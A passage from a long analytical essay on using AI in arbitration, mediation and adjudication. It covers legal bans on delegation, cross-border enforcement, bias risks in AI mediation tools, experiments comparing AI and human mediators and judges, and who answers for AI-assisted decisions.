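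The AAA could answer that the law forbids only an *arbitrator* to delegate, and that in its procedure the parties and the institution assign the first draft to the software before the human arbitrator does anything. The arbitrator would then delegate nothing and simply review what the parties asked for. This reading is clever but probably too narrow, because it would let an institution avoid the law by switching on the software itself, which legislators can hardly have intended. The AAA would do better to argue that the human keeps the decision by editing the issues and rewriting the draft, though its own phrase "preliminary decision" weakens that argument.

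Federal law might also override the ban. The US Supreme Court does not allow states to interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration under the FAA, and Horton sees a risk that a categorical ban on AI would do so. California could argue that having a person decide is one of those attributes. California's law also does not specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule. The losing party would presumably argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers, and would face the same problem of proof as LaPaglia.

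### Enforcing an award in another country

A winning party may need a foreign court's help if the loser's money is abroad. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a few exceptions. None of the exceptions mentions AI, but Article V(1)(d) allows a court to refuse enforcement if the arbitrator did not follow the procedure the parties agreed on.

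The ground that succeeded in *ARIHQ* closely resembles this exception. It also resembles a provision in the Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes. Wolters Kluwer therefore expects the judgment to be useful to courts elsewhere, though they don't have to follow it. Most courts require more than a technical breach. Some require substantial injustice to a party, and others require the objecting party to show that the result would have been different.

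The choice between these tests could decide a case like *ARIHQ*. A court could easily find it unjust that a party lost C$1.2 million on the basis of imaginary cases. That party would find it much harder to prove that it would otherwise have won, because a real Court of Appeal decision supported the other side.

Suppose the subcontractor wins the roof dispute under the AAA's rules, and the main contractor's assets are in France. The contractor can hardly object to the use of an AI draft, because it agreed to it. It could argue that enforcing an award drafted by software would violate French public policy, another exception in the Convention. The subcontractor would have a good answer if a human arbitrator had read the file and been free to rewrite the draft, but a much weaker one if the arbitrator had signed it after two minutes.

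The law of the place of arbitration also matters. If a Californian court annulled the award because the arbitrator had broken the new law, a French court would have to decide whether to enforce it anyway. The Convention allows courts to refuse but does not require it, and French courts have sometimes enforced awards that courts elsewhere had annulled. The AAA has left cross-border disputes for a later phase of its system. Until then, parties who may need to enforce an award abroad have good reason to use an ordinary arbitrator, or at least to state in their agreement exactly what the software may do.

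## Mediation and who the human in the loop is

In mediation, the consumer and the trader make the decision, so the mediator has none to delegate to an AI system. If an arbitrator signs an AI draft without reading it, the trader may have to pay, but if a mediator reads out an AI system's proposal word for word, nobody owes anything until both parties agree. Mediators call this principle self-determination. Freiha and Pinho (2026), in *Mediação e Inteligência Artificial*, describe the mediator as a qualified spectator who is trained to help but may not press their own view.

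A rule that humans must make the decisions changes very little in mediation. The arbitration and mediation centre of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce adopted such a rule in July 2025, according to Chambers' *CAM-CCBC Issues Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In arbitration, the rule limits what the arbitrator may leave to software. In mediation, the parties make the decision even if software does all the mediating, so the rule doesn't settle who should check the software's work before the parties decide.

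### The mediator, the parties and an outside reviewer

Suppose the consumer and the trader try mediation over the €600 laptop, and the mediator uses an AI system to summarise the file, list the issues and suggest terms. The human in the loop could be the mediator, the parties or someone else at the mediation body.

A mediator has to read the file to notice what a summary leaves out. The mediator can also notice things that are in no document. *AI in Mediation. The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, mentions tone, hesitation, fatigue and what a lawyer chooses not to say. If the consumer goes quiet whenever the trader mentions liquid, the mediator can ask about it in private. But automation bias affects mediators too, and a mediator who wants a settlement has little reason to question a proposal that both sides seem ready to accept.

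The parties are best at catching proposals that ignore what they want. If the system suggests a repair by the end of the month, a consumer who needs a computer on Monday will say no. The parties can also correct mistakes about events they took part in. They can't easily notice that the system has left out evidence they never read, or that it would have suggested a higher figure to somebody else. A trader that mediates fifty claims a year has an advantage over a consumer who sees only one claim, because it can learn how the system tends to value them.

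By comparing many settlements, a reviewer at the mediation body could discover, for example, that consumers without lawyers get lower settlement suggestions for similar claims. The reviewer would find it much harder to tell what happened in a single case. A €300 settlement may suit a consumer who wants to be done with the matter, or it may result from a misleading summary, and the signed agreement looks the same either way. Some mediations also take place outside any institution. Ruivo (2026) finds that Portuguese law leaves private platforms free to operate outside any specific institutional framework.

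### Whether the mediator is enough

*The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, a 2026 Kluwer Mediation Blog post by a member of the AI committee of Brazil's national council of mediation and arbitration institutions, argues that the human in the loop is the judge in courts and the arbitrator in arbitration, but in mediation it is the mediator, who is already part of the process and "not a separate reviewer". Someone has to notice when to slow down, reframe a remark or leave a silence alone, and only a person in the session can do that.

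The argument about timing is good, because a reviewer who arrives after the parties have signed cannot protect a silence. But the contrast with other procedures is weaker than it looks, because judges and arbitrators who use AI are also checking software they use themselves. Unlike mediators, though, they usually leave written reasons. The fictitious authorities in *ARIHQ* came to light because they were in the award, and the losing party could look them up. A mediation typically leaves only a settlement agreement, which does not explain how the parties arrived at it. The mediator may well be the best person to supervise the software, but someone may still need to check the mediator.

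Others might object that mediation needs no overseer, because either party can veto any proposal without giving a reason and can still go to court. On this view, the parties already have full control, and a third person who could block a deal they both want would take some of it away. The European Commission's draft guidelines seem to rest on a similar idea, since they exclude procedures that end in a voluntary agreement from the AI Act's high-risk class.

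The objection is right about authority, but meaningful involvement also requires competence, information and time. A veto protects people only from terms they can recognise as bad, and a consumer who wrongly believes the evidence is against them will use it badly. The threat to walk away is also weaker when a court case would cost more than the laptop. Consent therefore protects the parties' preferences well, but does much less to ensure that they base their decision on correct facts.

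### How software can steer an agreement

The list of issues can favour one side before anyone has discussed them. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026) advises asking AI tools for phrases like "Whether the completion date was extended" in place of "Company A's wrongful delay". In the laptop dispute, "What caused the fault in the charging port?" is neutral. "How should the parties share the cost of the liquid damage?" is just as polite, but it assumes the trader is right.

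Software can also reword what the parties say to each other. ToneMeter, a feature of the co-parenting app OurFamilyWizard, flags messages that may sound aggressive. Vertin (2024) considers this consistent with self-determination because the sender chooses whether to rewrite the message. *LLMediator* (2023), an experimental platform built on GPT-4, also drafts messages for the mediator. Making a message calmer can weaken it. If a consumer's "the law entitles me to a refund" becomes "I hope we can find a solution", the message is friendlier but no longer claims a right. Slaw recommends checking that a rewritten message keeps the speaker's meaning and even the level of emotion.

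Summaries have a similar weakness. Slaw warns that a detailed and forceful brief may carry disproportionate weight in an AI summary, and suggests wording the request neutrally and comparing the answers to several prompts. Here the trader's lawyer might submit four tidy pages, while the consumer, whose computer is broken, sends a dozen messages typed on a phone.

A settlement figure can influence people just by coming first, which psychologists call anchoring. A figure from a machine may also seem neutral because no person chose it. In the lease dispute that the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes, ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 was well below the $335,000 midpoint between the two positions. It was also exactly half of the landlord's demand, which may be a coincidence. The mediator kept the number secret, so it could not anchor the bargaining, but in an open session either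 side could reasonably have asked where it came from.

According to an editorial comment on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, current models can predict settlement figures to within 10 per cent of the final outcome. That is impressive if the parties never see the prediction, but if the mediator mentions it, they may settle close to it because they heard it, making the model seem more accurate than it is.

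The least visible influence comes from what the parties say in private. Mediators often meet each side alone, in a session called a caucus, and promise not to pass on what they hear. The Singapore Mediation Centre tells mediators not to use a single AI chat for several unrelated mediations. A similar danger exists within one mediation, because if the mediator types both sides' confidences into one chat and asks for a compromise, the answer can depend on those confidences without quoting them.

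Human mediators also frame issues, summarise, suggest figures and know both sides' secrets, and much of their skill lies in doing this fairly. But a mediator who passes on an AI system's wording or figure may not know that it favours one side, and if many mediators use the same system, the same bias can affect thousands of disputes.

### A €250 settlement

Suppose the AI summary of the laptop file mentions the residue in the charging port but leaves out the sentence in the repair report that gives a factory cleaning product as a possible source. After reading the summary, the consumer guesses that a court would award the €600 with a probability of one in three. Ignoring costs and delay, the claim is then worth

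€600 × 1/3 = €200

In separate caucuses, the consumer tells the mediator that €200 would be acceptable, and the trader says it would pay up to €450 to be rid of the case. The mediator enters both limits and asks the system for a figure that both sides are likely to accept. The system returns €250. The mediator presents this as a sensible compromise given the evidence, and both parties sign.

The trader and the consumer each did better than their private limit, and nobody forced them to settle. But both would have accepted any figure between €200 and €450, so their consent isn't evidence that €250 was fair. Of the €250 between their limits, the trader kept €200 and the consumer got €50. The consumer's limit also depended on the summary. A consumer who knew about the cleaning product might have put the chance of winning at two in three, valued the claim at €400 and turned down the offer.

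The consumer could have found the omission by reading the report, but the summary was meant to make that unnecessary. A mediator who had read the report would probably have pointed out the missing sentence, and the consumer would have raised their limit. The same mediator might still have accepted the figure, since €250 on a €600 claim looks like an ordinary compromise. An outside reviewer with only the signed agreement would find nothing wrong, but one who could also see the mediator's prompts would learn that the mediator entered both private limits just before the figure came out.

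The mediator could have helped by showing both parties the relevant page of the report before anyone mentioned a number, and by keeping the parties' private limits out of the system. The consumer might still have taken €250 to have the money that week, but the decision would have been more fully the consumer's own.

### Experiments with AI mediators

In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 imaginary disputes of four messages each. In one, a customer wants a laptop repaired and the manufacturer refuses, blaming the customer for the damage. For every dispute, a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o separately picked up to three of 13 types of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information. The person then wrote a message to the parties, and GPT-4o wrote one based on the interventions the person had picked. Evaluators compared the results without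 knowing which were GPT-4o's.

The evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and rated them equal in nine. The paper reports this as 62 per cent "better than or equivalent", which is accurate but makes a near tie sound like a clear win. The difference was larger for the messages, with GPT-4o's rated better in 60 per cent of cases and at least as good in 84 per cent. Co-authors of the paper wrote the human messages. None of the writers or evaluators had mediation training or was a native English speaker, which may have favoured the more fluent model.

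No party ever replied to these messages, so the evaluators judged how a message read and not what it achieved. In one dispute, party A wanted B to delete A's picture from social media. The human told B to delete it, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different image that both of them found funny, and the evaluator preferred this. GPT-4o's message is closer to how mediators are supposed to speak, since they do not rule on the law, but it doesn't mention any right A may have to get the picture deleted.

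Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, also compared a GPT model with novices. They used *KODIS* (2025), a collection of online role plays about a refund. The buyer of a basketball jersey believes the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, their fuller account of the research, reports that GPT-4 read 1,782 of these conversations step by step and scored the need for a mediator from one to ten. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that settled.

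They then showed 106 people two interventions in the same dispute, one by GPT-4 and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which. Seventy-one people chose GPT-4's and 35 chose the untrained person's. This test used only 20 disputes, all of which were already over, and included only disputes where both GPT-4 and the untrained person had chosen to step in.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues put untrained human mediators into 98 live role plays. The parties settled 81 per cent of the time when the mediator intervened and 77 per cent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own performance higher than the parties did. The researchers then worked out when GPT-4o would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11 per cent ended in impasse, compared with 29 per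 cent in the other half.

These findings don't show that GPT-4o would have settled more disputes, because they are correlations and GPT-4o never spoke to anyone. The measure of similarity also tends to be high in short, calm conversations where neither mediator has much to say, and those probably settle anyway. Similarity in the reasons for intervening is less open to this objection, and it was also correlated with fewer impasses.

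In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had an AI mediator talk to people during a live dispute. They recruited 164 people to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal but got no bonus if they walked away.

| Mediator | Disputes | Agreements | Ended in impasse |
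|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 29 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 21 | 58.0% |

The differences in impasse rates could easily be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that AI mediation leads to more settlements. On a scale from zero to one, the negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, while human mediators had no significant effect. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for a retracted review, at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers got significantly more of what they wanted with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined gains followed the same pattern, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

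The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes generative AI as ill-equipped to help parties with strong emotions, and this result is some evidence against that view, at least in a text chat. However, another AI model did the scoring. Its ratings of anger agreed moderately with people's, but its ratings of fear, which also counted as a negative emotion, hardly agreed at all. Less anger also isn't always better, because a consumer who stops sounding angry may have given up rather than calmed down. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely.

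The mediators in this experiment, human and AI, could see how much each side valued every issue. Real mediators learn this only if the parties trust them enough to tell them. Such information helps a mediator find trades, but the system in the €250 settlement also used it to find a figure near the consumer's limit. Hale and Gratch note that the AI mediator leaned towards the evaluative style of mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions. Its influence on the terms therefore matters more, and the experiment did not test whether sellers understood what they were giving up.

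None of these studies used a real dispute. Participants in the live experiments were paid a few dollars to play a role, and nobody had to hand over money afterwards, so the results cannot show whether parties keep to settlements that an AI mediator helped them reach. The studies included no trained mediators, no private sessions, and no cases like a separation after domestic violence, where one person may agree out of fear and a mediator may need to stop the process. No experiment tested the arrangement that most professional guidance recommends, in which a human mediator supervises an AI one. In the last experiment, untrained human mediators did no better than no mediator at all, so adding a person without training is unlikely to be much of a safeguard.

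### Guidelines for mediators

In June 2025, the mediation committee of the International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide lawyers' organisation, published its *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation*. The guidelines suggest how mediators, parties, their representatives and institutions can use generative AI, identify risks, and include a sample statement for telling participants about AI. In November 2025, the Institute for Certification and Training of Lusophone Mediators (ICFML) published a guide to the ethical and responsible use of AI, the first volume in a series on professional practice. The ICFML is a non-profit that sets standards for mediation in Portuguese-speaking countries (Henry, *ICFML's International Negotiation and Mediation Summer School in Portugal*).

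The Kluwer Mediation Blog post singles out these two as written for mediation, while most other frameworks are written for judges or arbitrators. It finds that all the frameworks share the same principles but differ in their specific rules.

The shared principle on supervision is that humans must stay in control and that whoever uses a tool must understand it. In the IBA's sample statement, as Slaw describes it, users confirm that they will not treat AI output as final authority. The mediator in the €250 settlement could honestly have signed that statement, because the final authority was the parties' agreement. A promise to compare every AI summary with the original documents before showing it to anyone would be more useful.

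The Kluwer Mediation Blog post finds the least agreement on disclosure. The frameworks agree that transparency matters but not on what form it should take. The IBA offers a statement that people can adapt where disclosure is required or helpful, and encourages them to identify their tools. In the Singapore Mediation Centre's template, the mediator describes what the tools are for and invites the parties to ask which ones they are. Under either approach, the consumer could know from the start that the mediator uses AI and still not know that the €250 came from it. Telling the parties at the moment a figure or summary comes from software would be more informative than a general notice.

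Both guides stress confidentiality. The IBA's sample statement refers to the tool's terms and the user's data protection duties. The Singapore Mediation Centre sets more specific rules. It bars mediators from putting confidential material into a public AI tool and requires them to remove identifying details on any platform that lacks business-grade protection. Slaw adds that deleting names may not be enough in a small community or specialised industry, where the facts themselves identify the parties.

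The guides also differ in reach. The IBA's guidelines cover only generative AI and exclude software that follows fixed rules. They therefore do not cover a calculator that uses a formula to turn the parties' offers into a settlement figure, although it can anchor the bargaining just as well as generative AI can. The IBA does not license mediators, so its guidelines are voluntary. The ICFML certifies mediators and could in principle make its guide a condition of certification.

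### What outside review would cost

Mediation depends on people saying things they would never say in court. A consumer might admit in caucus that a glass of water once tipped over near the laptop, because the mediator has promised not to tell the trader. The law often backs this promise. In Brazil, according to a guide that Freiha and Pinho cite, parties generally may not use what they learned in mediation in a later court case or arbitration, and may not call the mediator as a witness. Exceptions include some crimes.

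A reviewer checking whether an AI system misled the consumer would need the material that these rules protect. The final agreement isn't enough, as the €250 case shows, so the reviewer would have to read the summaries, the mediator's prompts and perhaps notes of the private sessions. If the consumer knows that a stranger may read about the glass of water, they may not mention it, and the mediator has less information. This problem affects every mediation that might be reviewed, including the great majority that nobody complains about.

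The reviewer's other duties can make matters worse, because some bodies mediate first and impose a decision if mediation fails. If the reviewer or a colleague later has to decide who damaged the laptop, what the consumer said in confidence has in practice become evidence. To prevent this, the body would have to keep its reviewers apart from its decision-makers, which is expensive for a small scheme. An hour of a reviewer's time is also a lot to spend on a €600 claim.

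Records present a similar dilemma. The Singapore Mediation Centre advises mediators to keep the significant prompts in their file. Nobody could reconstruct how the system arrived at €250 without these prompts, but they are also a written account of both parties' secrets that someone could leak or a party could try to obtain in a later lawsuit.

Tan and colleagues used invented disputes because real ones contain too much private information for people to share. A mediation body can use the same method to test its software. It could write a fictional laptop dispute and run it through the system many times with the consumer's private limit set at €200, then again with the limit at €350 and everything else unchanged. If the suggested figure rises with the limit, the system is using what the consumer said in confidence. The body could test summaries in the same way, by adding a sentence about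 a cleaning product to the dispute and counting how often the summaries include it. These tests would let the body fix or drop a faulty system without reading real files, but they would not reveal what happened in any particular mediation or help a consumer who has already signed.

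## Whether fairness requires a human decision-maker

A party who distrusts an AI mediator can refuse to settle, but an arbitral award or an ombudsman's binding decision takes effect whether or not the loser agrees. Many people would think such a decision unfair if no person had made it, however accurate the software was.

### The argument from a hearing

The most persuasive version of the objection starts from the right to be heard:

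1. Before a body imposes a decision on people, they have a right to a hearing.
2. A hearing requires someone who can understand what the parties say and answer for the decision.
3. An AI system cannot be that someone.
4. Therefore, a person must decide.

The right to a hearing can be defended on practical grounds, because the parties know things the decision-maker does not, and also on moral grounds. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, thought adjudication consists in letting the parties present proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, a body that makes this participation meaningless is no longer really adjudicating.

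Fairness does not always require a right to speak to the decision-maker in person, because many fair procedures have no hearing. Some arbitrators decide on documents alone, and if both sides agree that a complaint arrived after a fixed deadline, there may be nothing to discuss. But the parties to a documents-only arbitration still put their case in writing, and a right to do that before the decision takes effect is enough for the rest of the argument.

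A hearing requires the decision-maker to understand what is said, not just record it. If a consumer points out that the repair report mentions a cleaning product, and the decision-maker can't see why that matters, the consumer has not been heard. Answering for a decision means giving the real reasons for it, defending them when challenged, and facing some consequence if they are indefensible.

In existing institutions, the people who understand a case are often not the people accountable for the decision. A jury in a common-law court hears the evidence, but it usually gives no reasons and faces no consequences for a poor verdict. A minister answers to parliament for benefit decisions that officials made. If these arrangements can be fair, a fair procedure needs both understanding and accountability, but they need not come from the same person.

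The better argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that a human adjudicator lives under the same law as the parties, knows what it is like to lose money or face a false accusation, and can lose their reputation over a bad decision. An older argument was that computers handled language badly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which ungrammatical distractors in a passage cut the accuracy of some programs from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Language models have since made this a poor argument. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, calls the incompatibilities between AI and judicial decision-making structural, which suggests that a better model would not remove them.

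The reply is that the consumer mainly needs the decision-maker to follow the argument. If a system finds the sentence about the cleaning product, explains how it weakens the trader's case and changes its answer when the consumer corrects a date, it has served most of the purpose of a hearing. A tired human may do less, even with a lifetime of relevant experience. The case for a human decision-maker is much stronger on accountability, because a tribunal cannot usefully discipline or dismiss a model. Only the people who build the model or choose to use it can answer for its decisions.

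Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is stronger than they support. They imply only that a person who has heard the parties must be able to determine the result before it binds them. A human can meet this condition by deciding every case, or by deciding a case afresh whenever either party asks, as long as the software's decision has no effect in the meantime.

### What makes people regard a procedure as fair

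Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people want a hearing. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker explained it by influence, since people who speak may change the outcome. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, found that people who deal with courts and the police also care how those institutions treat them. Tyler's account has four main elements:

- voice, the chance to tell one's side;
- neutrality, or decisions based on rules and facts;
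- respect for the person and their rights;
- trust that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do the right thing.

People who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them.

Giving people a say can make a procedure seem fairer to them even when it cannot change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, participants received a work target. Some could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did. This supports giving people a hearing for reasons other than accuracy. But an institution can also use a sham hearing to make people feel better, so research on perceived fairness cannot settle whether a procedure is fair.

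Software could plausibly do well on neutrality because it has no personal ties to the parties, although it can still be biased. Trust is probably harder for it to earn, because trust concerns the decision-maker's motives. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* argues from procedural justice theory that using AI for judicial decisions can harm people's perceptions of the process. If the argument from a hearing describes how people think, their main objection would be that a machine cannot listen or understand.

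### Experiments with human and AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American adults. In the first, each participant read about a man called John Smith, who was denied bail, a lighter sentence for manslaughter or a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the refund case, John said the lens had a smudge that discoloured his photographs. The retailer disagreed, and the dispute went to arbitration.

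The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether others could work out how much each factor had counted. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from one to seven. The second experiment used only the bail case.

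| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 (1,710 people) | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Others can follow how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Participants therefore saw some value in a hearing before an algorithm, and neither experiment found a clear difference between the value of that hearing and one before a human. In the second experiment, an algorithm that gave John a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who gave neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", though a human who gave both still scored higher. Offsetting is most relevant to small claims, where software might give everyone a hearing that a human adjudicator has no time for.

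The type of case affected fairness ratings more than the type of judge did. In the refund dispute, even the human arbitrator averaged 3.6, below the midpoint of the scale, and the algorithm averaged 3.2. An algorithm that gave John the maximum prison sentence averaged 4.4. Participants may distrust private arbitration, or they may have thought that John deserved his money back.

The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether John would feel he had a good chance to speak. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap between human and algorithm, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent, and the chance to speak for only 2 per cent. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from a hearing. It suggests that good evidence of accuracy could narrow the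 gap.

These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions, and about 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained. Participants were judging a stranger's case, and someone who had just lost their own case might care more about voice. The experiments took place before most people had talked to a language model, so opinions may have changed since then, in either direction.

More recent experiments have added a human reviewer. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was either thorough or brief, according to a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a seminar on an earlier version of the paper. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair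 than the human. Adding a reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated joint human and AI decisions about as fair as human ones, and AI decisions as less fair. Outside the courts, the amount of human involvement may matter more. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran an experiment on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated machine predictions with high human involvement highest and full automation lowest.

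The 2026 result weakens the hope that public opinion will ensure meaningful human review. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court said, quoting a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not think judges outsource their work, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). An institution could satisfy the public with a ten-second human review and still leave the judgment to software, a practice that Chen, Hermstrüwer and their co-authors warn against as "human-washing".

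Explanations can also help people contest decisions, a use that fairness ratings do not capture. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

### Judges who depart from the law

If people worry largely about accuracy, it matters how well AI systems apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether a precedent supported the conviction and in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which should have been legally irrelevant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students had behaved more like GPT-4o than like the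 judges. Sympathy affected some newer models' decisions, though nearly always much less than precedent did.

The second case was a more ordinary one about a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied. Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000 for the victim's pain and other non-financial losses, while Kansas law capped these damages at $250,000. In some versions, a Wyoming rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a more flexible South Dakota standard favored the law of the state where both parties lived.

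GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party, but the judges applied the cap in only 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, while some older models did no better than the judges.

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh other connections, such as where the accident happened. This explanation doesn't apply to Wyoming, whose rule doesn't let judges weigh those connections. When the accident happened in Kansas and the victim was sympathetic, only about a third of the judges applied the cap that the rule required. Each version had only about eight judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks, so the exact share is unreliable.

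Close adherence to the law counts in a model's favour because it makes results predictable, treats like cases alike and keeps the adjudicator's private opinions out of the case. A judge who avoided the cap under the Wyoming rule made the defendant liable for an extra $500,000 that the law did not allow. Departures from the law can also be harsh. Posner and Saran discuss research on bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. A predictive model that considered only that risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

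Strict rule-following can count against a model because rules sometimes produce injustice, and judges who notice help to change them. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* treats fidelity to the law and conscience as separate parts of judicial fairness. Kansas's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, but it did so openly and gave reasons that others could criticise. A judge who quietly misapplies a rule to reach a better result hides the real reason from the losing party, who then cannot challenge it. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. This weakens the claim that human adjudicators, unlike machines, answer for their decisions by explaining them.

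Perfect consistency can also hide that a legal question has more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 100 South Dakota runs, although Posner and Saran think the standard allows others. When judges disagree about such a standard, lawyers can see that the question is open and appeal. If one model decides every case, a debatable reading of the standard can become the rule without anyone having argued for it.

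Posner and Saran take GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a sign that it was a worse judge than the professionals. That inference is weak, because students can be worse judges in general and still apply a particular precedent correctly. They suggest more convincingly that AI could resolve low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly allows that AI could manage repetitive small claims, and describes the possibility of appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

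An ombudsman who may decide according to what is fair sometimes has to judge whether to excuse a missed deadline. Suppose a consumer complains two days late because the trader's helpline said to wait. A model can generate arguments for and against excusing the delay, but people should decide how forgiving the scheme is and defend that choice.

### Who answers for the decision

Signing a decision makes someone formally responsible for it, even if they had little chance to prevent a mistake. In 2019 M.C. Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to the position of people who take the blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

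One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators. A caseworker who approves a hundred AI drafts a day is in a similar position, and an office that can blame the caseworker has less reason to fix the software or reduce the caseload.

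Human adjudicators are not fully accountable either. Many legal systems protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their awards. An arbitrator may lose future appointments over an award like the one in *ARIHQ*, but that does not compensate the parties for having to start again.

*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which AI helps write opinions while the judge keeps control and responsibility. Control and responsibility need to go together. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) considers what would follow if courts made judges responsible under the AI Act for overseeing the high-risk AI tools they use. A judge can reasonably be held responsible for how they read one file, but not for a fault that shows up only across thousands of files.

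People and organisations should therefore be responsible for what they control. The caseworker is responsible for reading the file, the manager for allowing enough time to read it, and the developer for defects in the software. The ombudsman's office is answerable to the parties for all of this, since it chose the system. It should correct the affected decisions itself instead of making the consumer find out who was at fault.

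Some power over decisions may remain with people nobody appointed to judge. Lawfare warns that judges who rely on language models to interpret the law transfer influence to unaccountable private interests, and Winter (2022) considers protecting judicial independence an unsolved problem for AI judging. If a developer updates its model and the new version treats residue in a charging port as proof of liquid damage, thousands of consumers could start losing claims without any change in the law. Having a person sign each decision does little to prevent this if the signers usually adopt the model's draft. The office deciding the claims could do more by testing each update before using it and keeping the old version for comparison.

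### When a person must decide

The argument from a hearing supports a human decision-maker when a binding decision depends on contested values or a judgment of someone's character, as in sentencing or a dispute over a child's care. The adjudicator then has to decide what should matter as well as what happened. A party can reasonably insist on someone who lives under the same rules and can openly justify an exception, even if this makes the decision somewhat less accurate.

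The €600 laptop claim depends mostly on a fact, and both sides can put their evidence in writing. In such a case, the argument supports a right to a human hearing or appeal, but not a human decision every time. The person must reconsider the whole dispute, hear both the consumer and the trader, and be able to change the result before anyone has to pay. The right must also be easy to use. A late complaint that raises a question of fairness should go to a person from the start.

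Public opinion alone does not show that fairness requires a human decision-maker. People rate human judges as fairer than AI, but much of the gap closes when the AI process includes a hearing and a clear decision, and the gap can disappear when human review is only a token step. Accountability does not require a human in each case either, because an organisation can answer for a system it controls. If the only question is whether a complaint met a fixed deadline, and both sides agree on the dates, the parties would have nothing to argue about at a human hearing.

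## Whether parties may choose to do without a human

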